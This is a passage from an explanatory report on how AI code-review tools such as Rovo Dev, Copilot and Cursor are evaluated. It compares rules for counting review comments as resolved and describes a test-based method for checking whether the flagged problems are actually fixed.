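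That is less impressive than it sounds. If half the comments are rejected, a program that flags every comment has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 score of 67%. Another of the trained models came close to flagging every comment, with a recall of 96%, a precision of 52% and an F1 score of 68%.

Lin and colleagues propose using such a model to block comments before developers see them. If developers would reject 50 of 100 comments, a filter with the best model's precision and recall would block about 44 of those 50, but also about 20 of the 50 that developers would have accepted or discussed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time an unwanted comment wastes and how serious the missed problems are. They trained the model only on comments that drew a reply, so its accuracy on the 90.7% that drew none is unknown.

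The result does not show whether teams reject comments for similar reasons. The researchers took the test comments from the same projects as the training data, so the model could have learned to recognise a project's code and predict that team's habits. Testing it on projects absent from the training data would show how much of what it learned applies to other teams.

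## Resolution rates at Atlassian and GitHub, and a test of whether resolved means fixed

Developers rated about 10% of AutoCommenter's review comments and replied to 9.3% of CodeRabbit's. To judge the rest, companies measure the resolution rate, the share of comments that someone had dealt with by the time the author merged the code. This rate covers every comment, requires no extra work from developers and is available within days, so a company can use it to compare two versions of an AI reviewer or to train a model.

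Atlassian made the resolution rate the main measure of its AI reviewer, Rovo Dev, and likened it to precision, the share of a program's positive answers that are correct. That comparison assumes that resolved comments were correct, which depends on the rule for counting resolutions.

### Four rules for calling a comment resolved

| A comment counts as resolved if | Used by | Wrongly counted | Wrongly left out |
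|---|---|---|---|
| Someone closes its thread | Cynthia and colleagues | The author closes it because they disagree | The author fixes the problem but leaves the thread open |
| The commented line changes | Atlassian | The author reformats the line | The author fixes the problem on another line |
| The AI reviewer no longer makes the comment on the new version | Google, for AutoCommenter | An unrelated edit changes the model's output | The model repeats the comment despite the fix |
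| A language model judges that the change deals with the comment | Sun and colleagues | The model accepts an inadequate fix | The fix is in a file the model did not see |

Under the thread rule, the result depends on who closes the thread. Cynthia and colleagues studied 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in popular Python projects, and found that 71% of the threads had been closed. The pull request's author, whose code the comment had criticised, closed 84% of those threads. AI agents closed 1,627 threads without a person's involvement. GitHub also lets a project block merging until every thread is closed, so an author who disagrees with a comment may close its thread just to merge the code.

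Changed lines are harder to dispute and easy to count. Bitbucket, Atlassian's code-hosting service, already labels a comment "outdated" when its line changes. But the label doesn't show why the author changed the line. Google partly addressed this by hand-checking a sample of AutoCommenter's vanished comments, which lowered its estimate from 50% to about 40%.

A language model can be used to check code beyond the commented line, but someone still has to decide how much of a fix counts as addressing the comment. Sun and colleagues counted a comment as addressed if the code's author had fully dealt with at least one of its points, even if the comment made several.

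### Which comments Atlassian's developers act on

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a year in which Atlassian used the tool on more than 1,900 of its own code repositories. The tool wrote over 54,000 comments, and 38.7% of them led to code changes in later commits, compared with 44.5% of human reviewers' comments.

In *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at 4,000 of Rovo Dev's comments from June and July 2025. They counted a comment as resolved if a later commit changed the exact line it was attached to, and used GPT-4.1 to sort the comments by type.

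| Type of comment | Example | Comments | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | A variable has a confusing name | 1,354 | 43.3% |
| Bugs | A condition has a logical error | 952 | 41.9% |
| Maintainability | A value should not be fixed in the code | 1,333 | 36.2% |
| Design | The code needs a different structure | At most 361 | 28.6% |

The difference between readability and bugs could be due to chance, but the other differences are too large for that. GPT-4.1's labels agreed only moderately with people's on a sample of 100 comments (kappa 0.42). Random labeling mistakes make groups look more alike, so the true differences may be larger.

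The rule itself probably accounts for some of the gap for design. An author who agrees that a function has a logical error will usually edit the line in question, but one who agrees that a class does too much may create a new file or leave the work for another pull request. Atlassian notes that developers are less likely to resolve design comments "right away in the same pull-request".

To compare what people and the AI reviewer comment on, Goldman and colleagues took 300 merged pull requests with 465 human comments and had Rovo Dev review the same code, which produced 702 comments. Bugs accounted for 18.2% of the AI comments and 6.5% of the human ones, while readability accounted for 33.2% of the AI comments and 46.0% of the human ones. They don't report resolution rates by comment type for human reviewers.

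This difference in subject matter doesn't seem to explain why developers resolve a larger share of people's comments. If they resolved each type of comment at Rovo Dev's rate, with the design rate applied to everything outside the first three types, they would resolve about 38% of comments from either source. People's comments may be right more often, or code authors may find it harder to ignore a colleague.

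Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also report that the median time to complete a pull request fell by 30.8%, and that human reviewers wrote 35.6% fewer comments. Google's randomised experiment with AutoCommenter, by contrast, found no significant change in review time. Atlassian says an earlier figure of 30% compares pull requests resolved by the agent with those resolved by humans. If the 30.8% comes from the same kind of comparison, it could partly reflect simple changes needing less human attention. Reviewers may have written fewer comments because they had less left to point out, or because they read the code less carefully.

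### A filter trained on past resolution

Atlassian also uses resolution to decide which new comments developers see. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe three stages.

1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes comments, using the code change, the description of the pull request and the linked task in Jira, Atlassian's project tracker.
2. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, removes comments that don't match the code.
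3. A third model, based on the open-source ModernBERT, estimates how likely each remaining comment is to be resolved. The system posts those that score above a threshold.

Atlassian trained the third model on more than 53,000 past comments, each labelled by whether the line it was attached to had later changed, and set the threshold by A/B testing. The company reports that the filter raised the resolution rate to between 40% and 45% while the tool's coverage stayed similar. By comparison, its engineers resolved about 45% of comments written by humans.

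Atlassian trained an earlier version of the filter on about 10,000 comments from a limited number of repositories. When the company extended Rovo Dev to all its repositories, the resolution rate fell from about 40% to 33%, and it recovered only after Atlassian retrained the filter on the larger set of repositories. The first filter had evidently learned patterns that did not hold across the company. However, the rate stayed steady when Atlassian replaced the model that wrote the comments, even though it did not retrain the filter.

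Atlassian's *developer productivity improved with rovo dev* treats a resolution as "a clear, actionable suggestion that triggered a code change", but the training label records only that the line changed. The filter therefore removes vague remarks such as "needs improvement", but it may also remove some comments that developers would want.

When Atlassian published its account, the filter read only the text of the comment. If Rovo Dev writes "this will fail if the list is empty" about two functions, both comments get the same score, even if only one of the functions can ever receive an empty list. The filter can learn which subjects and phrasings tend to precede an edit, but the second stage has to catch false statements about the code.

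Correct comments that lead to changes elsewhere also enter the training data as failures. Design comments are especially likely to be mislabeled this way, and Rovo Dev may already post fewer of them. About 22% of the 702 comments it wrote for the 300 past pull requests fell outside readability, bugs and maintainability, compared with 9% of the 4,000 from ordinary use. The two samples come from different pull requests, and Goldman and colleagues don't say whether the 702 had passed through the filter. Atlassian had also used simpler filters that kept only certain categories of comment, which could also have lowered the share.

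The filter also ignores how much a comment is worth. Suppose authors act on half of all comments about spelling, and each fix saves a later reader one minute. Suppose they act on a fifth of warnings about data loss, and each fix saves five hours. A spelling comment is then worth half a minute on average, and a warning is worth an hour. With a threshold of 40%, the system would post the spelling comments and block the warnings.

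Developers never see the comments that Atlassian's filter blocks, just as they never see the suggestions that Cursor's Tab stops making, so retraining may not stop the filter from blocking useful comments. Atlassian could post a small random sample of the comments that the filter would block and have engineers judge whether they were correct and worth acting on. This would show what share of the blocked comments are useful.

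### Thumbs and resolved problems at GitHub

GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, published in March 2026, describes two measures of how Copilot's reviews perform in real use. One is developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and the other is whether developers resolve the problems Copilot flags before merging the code.

Comparing ratings with code changes can help correct both measures. A developer who gives a comment a thumbs down but still changes the code may have thought the edit pointless and made it to get the pull request approved. A thumbs up with no change may mean that the developer agreed but put the work off. This comparison is possible only for rated comments, which are a small share of the total.

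GitHub published neither a resolution rate nor its rule for counting a problem as resolved. It reported that a stronger reasoning model raised the rate of positive feedback by 6%, while reviews took 16% longer. It also reported that a redesign had raised positive feedback by 8.1%. It is unclear whether GitHub measured positive feedback as a share of rated comments or of all comments. If it used all comments, the share could rise simply because more developers rated them.

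Copilot posts nothing in 29% of its reviews and averages about 5.1 comments per review. GitHub presents posting nothing as better than posting noise, and it may well be. But withholding comments can also inflate a resolution rate, just as hiding doubtful suggestions inflates an acceptance rate.

By September, GitHub was reporting a different measure, the average number of addressed comments per review, which doesn't have this weakness. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) describes an experiment in which several agents, instead of one, produced Copilot's cheaper "Lite" reviews. That average rose by 47% for serious problems, 31% for moderate ones and 11% for minor ones, while the cost fell by about 8%.

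A count of addressed comments rises when a reviewer posts useful comments that a more cautious one would have withheld, but it doesn't fall when the reviewer posts useless ones. If a reviewer goes from two addressed comments out of five to three out of ten, the count rises by 50% while the resolution rate falls from 40% to 30%. Developers also have seven comments to dismiss instead of three. GitHub would also need to publish the total number of comments to show whether the agents had become more accurate or were just commenting more. The breakdown by severity is still informative, since the largest gain was in the problems that presumably matter most.

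The same update lets Copilot close its own comments. When the author pushes a new commit, Copilot reviews the code again and closes the threads it classifies as dealt with. GitHub doesn't explain how Copilot classifies them. Either a person or Copilot may now have closed a thread, so the share of closed threads could jump without any change in what developers do.

Automatic closing may also skew the data on which reasons developers pick from GitHub's new menu when they close a comment themselves. If Copilot closes most of the comments that authors have acted on, more of the comments left for people to close will be unwelcome or wrong. Developers would then pick "Addressed" less often, even if Copilot's comments were no worse.

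### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

| AI reviewer | Resolution rate | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 73% | Someone closed the thread |
| Cursor | 67% | Someone closed the thread |
| Codex | 55% | Someone closed the thread |
| Rovo Dev | 39% | The commented code changed |
| CodeRabbit's older open-source tool | 19% | A language model judged the comment at least partly addressed |

The top three figures come from Cynthia and colleagues, the fourth from Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, and the last from Sun and colleagues. Alenezi also cites a rate of 73.8% for an AI reviewer at Beko but does not give the rule used to calculate it, so it may not be comparable to Copilot's 73%.

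Counting resolved comments differently could by itself produce a gap as wide as the one between Copilot and Rovo Dev. Suppose developers fix the problem in 40 of 100 comments, 30 by editing the commented line and ten by editing something else. They also edit the commented line in eight of the other 60 cases, for unrelated reasons. They close 70 threads, half of them for problems they have not fixed. The resolution rate is then 70% if it counts closed threads and 38% if it counts changed lines.

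In this example, the rate based on changed lines is close to the true 40% only because its errors nearly cancel out. Eighteen of the 100 comments have the wrong label. That makes little difference to a company reporting an average, but a filter trained on the labels would have all 18 errors in its training data.

Even rates that use the same rule can mislead if the reviewers comment on different things. Only 18% of Copilot's closed threads concerned functional defects, meaning code that was missing or did the wrong thing, compared with about 88% for Cursor and Codex. Many of Copilot's other closed threads were about documentation and alternative approaches. Copilot had the highest overall resolution rate, but it had the fewest closed threads on functional defects per 100 comments posted, with 13 compared with 49 for Codex and 59 for Cursor.

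This doesn't prove that Cursor is the best reviewer, since a closed thread doesn't necessarily mean the problem was fixed, and teams may value help with documentation. The projects that use each tool may also differ. A fair comparison would run the reviewers on the same pull requests, judge them by the same rule, and report results separately for each type of comment.

### One bug through five versions

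Alenezi uses a short example to show how a comment's status can differ from the state of the code. A function that reads a quantity from text should reject zero and negative numbers, but a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The table follows the code through four later versions and shows the results of the changed-line rule and of two sets of tests that are rerun on every version.

| Version | State of the code | Fixed? | Commented line changed | Test with −3 | Tests with −3, 0 and 7 |
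|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accepts −3 | No | Open | Open | Open |
| 1 | Reformatted, but works as before | No | Resolved | Open | Open |
| 2 | Rejects negative numbers but accepts 0 | No | Resolved | Resolved | Open |
| 3 | Rejects 0 and negative numbers, using a helper function | Yes | Resolved | Resolved | Resolved |
| 4 | Accepts 0 again, because someone changed the helper | No | Resolved | Resolved | Open |

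The changed-line rule counts the comment as resolved from version 1 onwards, although the code is correct only in version 3. Testing only −3 avoids the mistake on version 1 but misses the problem with zero. Using all three tests gives the right answer for every version. The test with 7 checks that the function still accepts a valid quantity, since a function that rejected everything would pass the other two.

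The thread rule's result depends on whether people choose to close the thread. If the author closes it after version 2, believing the problem solved, it will probably stay closed even when part of the problem returns in version 4.

Under the other two rules, the result depends on the model. A good AI reviewer would repeat its comment on version 1. On version 2, it might object to the zero in different words, and a program searching for the original comment could count that comment as resolved. In version 4, the new mistake is in the helper, perhaps in another file. A model given only the function named in the comment could easily miss it.

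### Testing whether the problem is gone

Alenezi turned the example into a controlled test. It covered 12 families of defects, including missing validation, database injection and poor error handling. Each family was a small two-file Python program with a review comment and six or seven hidden tests that defined a complete fix. Thirteen scripts simulated what a developer might do next, such as making a cosmetic edit, fixing only part of the problem, or fixing it and later breaking it again.

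This produced 441 concerns, each with its own history of later versions, and 1,284 assessments of whether the problem was still there. According to the hidden tests, it was present in 631 cases and fixed in 561. In the remaining 92, the tests could not run, for example because the function had a new name.

| Method | Remaining problems called resolved | Recurrences detected |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the commented line has changed | 73% | 5% |
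| Rerun the reviewer's own example | 37% | 45% |
| Run three tests, but stop once they pass | 30% | 0% |
| Rerun three tests taken from the hidden set | 11% | 80% |
| Rerun three tests written from the comment | 13% | 88% |

The changed-line rule wrongly counted 460 of the 631 remaining problems (72.9%) as resolved. It counted every cosmetic edit as a fix and never reopened a comment it had marked as resolved. It also counted 41 problems as unresolved when the author had fixed them by adding code around the commented line.

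Using more tests helped because a single example often passed after an incomplete fix. With five tests from the hidden set, the share of remaining problems called resolved fell to 2.6%. Rerunning the tests also helped, because a method that stopped at the first success could not detect when a later change broke the code again.

The three tests from the hidden set gave the method an unfair advantage, because they came from the same source as the right answers. Alenezi therefore had one AI agent write tests after seeing only the comment and the original code, and another write a separate set to define the right answers. In this test, 13% of remaining problems were called resolved, although with only 12 families the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 26%. The new right answers differed from those given by the original hidden tests in 92 of the 1,284 assessments, mostly because the comments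 were ambiguous. For example, one comment asked for a "dotted domain" in an email address without making clear whether the domain could end with a dot.

Alenezi's method, called REVAL, records which functions and settings each test depends on, and reruns a test only when one of them changes. It reached the same verdicts as rerunning every test on every version, with 34% fewer test runs. In this experiment it still took 3.3 times as long overall, because the tests were so fast that keeping the records took more time than skipping tests saved. The method should save time on slower tests, which are common in real projects.

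The histories were synthetic, and the 72.9% depends on which cases Alenezi chose to include, so it does not estimate how often the changed-line rule fails at Atlassian or anywhere else. Without the 194 cosmetic edits, for example, the same rule would have been wrong about 61% of the remaining problems. Alenezi also designed the partial fixes to pass the reviewer's example, which guaranteed that a single test would miss them. The experiment did not include closed threads or a language model's judgement, so it does not show how accurately Copilot closes its own comments.

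Alenezi proposes measuring how common these errors are by following about 300 review concerns from at least 15 real projects, with two people judging each version independently. The case for rechecking would be weaker if closed threads usually meant real repairs, or if fixed problems seldom came back. Rechecking with tests would also leave out many comments, because a test can show that a function rejects zero but not that a variable has a clearer name. Readability comments made up about a third of Goldman and colleagues' sample.

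### When a real fix is not worth the time

Better tests would reduce the number of comments that count as resolved while the problem remains, but they would not show whether a fix was worth making. Atlassian's developers changed the commented line about as often after comments on readability as after comments on bugs, but renaming a variable is unlikely to be as valuable as preventing a crash. Rovo Dev also lets developers apply its suggested edits with one click. This saves effort on good suggestions, but it may lead developers to accept trivial ones because accepting is quicker than arguing.

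Suppose an AI reviewer posts 100 comments that take a minute each to read, and the author correctly fixes 40 problems at five minutes each. That is 300 minutes of work, so each fix has to save 7.5 minutes on average to make up for it. If two of the fixes prevent faults that would each have taken five hours to track down, they save 600 minutes, and the team gains time overall even if the other 38 achieve nothing. If all 40 concern spacing and variable names, the team may well lose time, although the resolution rate is still 40%.

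GitHub's breakdown by severity partly separates these cases, but a severity label is still a prediction of the harm a fault would have caused if it hadn't been fixed. A company could check those predictions by withholding some comments at random and recording how much trouble the unreported problems later caused. It would have to leave out dangerous faults, such as security holes, so the value of the comments that could prevent the most harm would be the hardest to measure.
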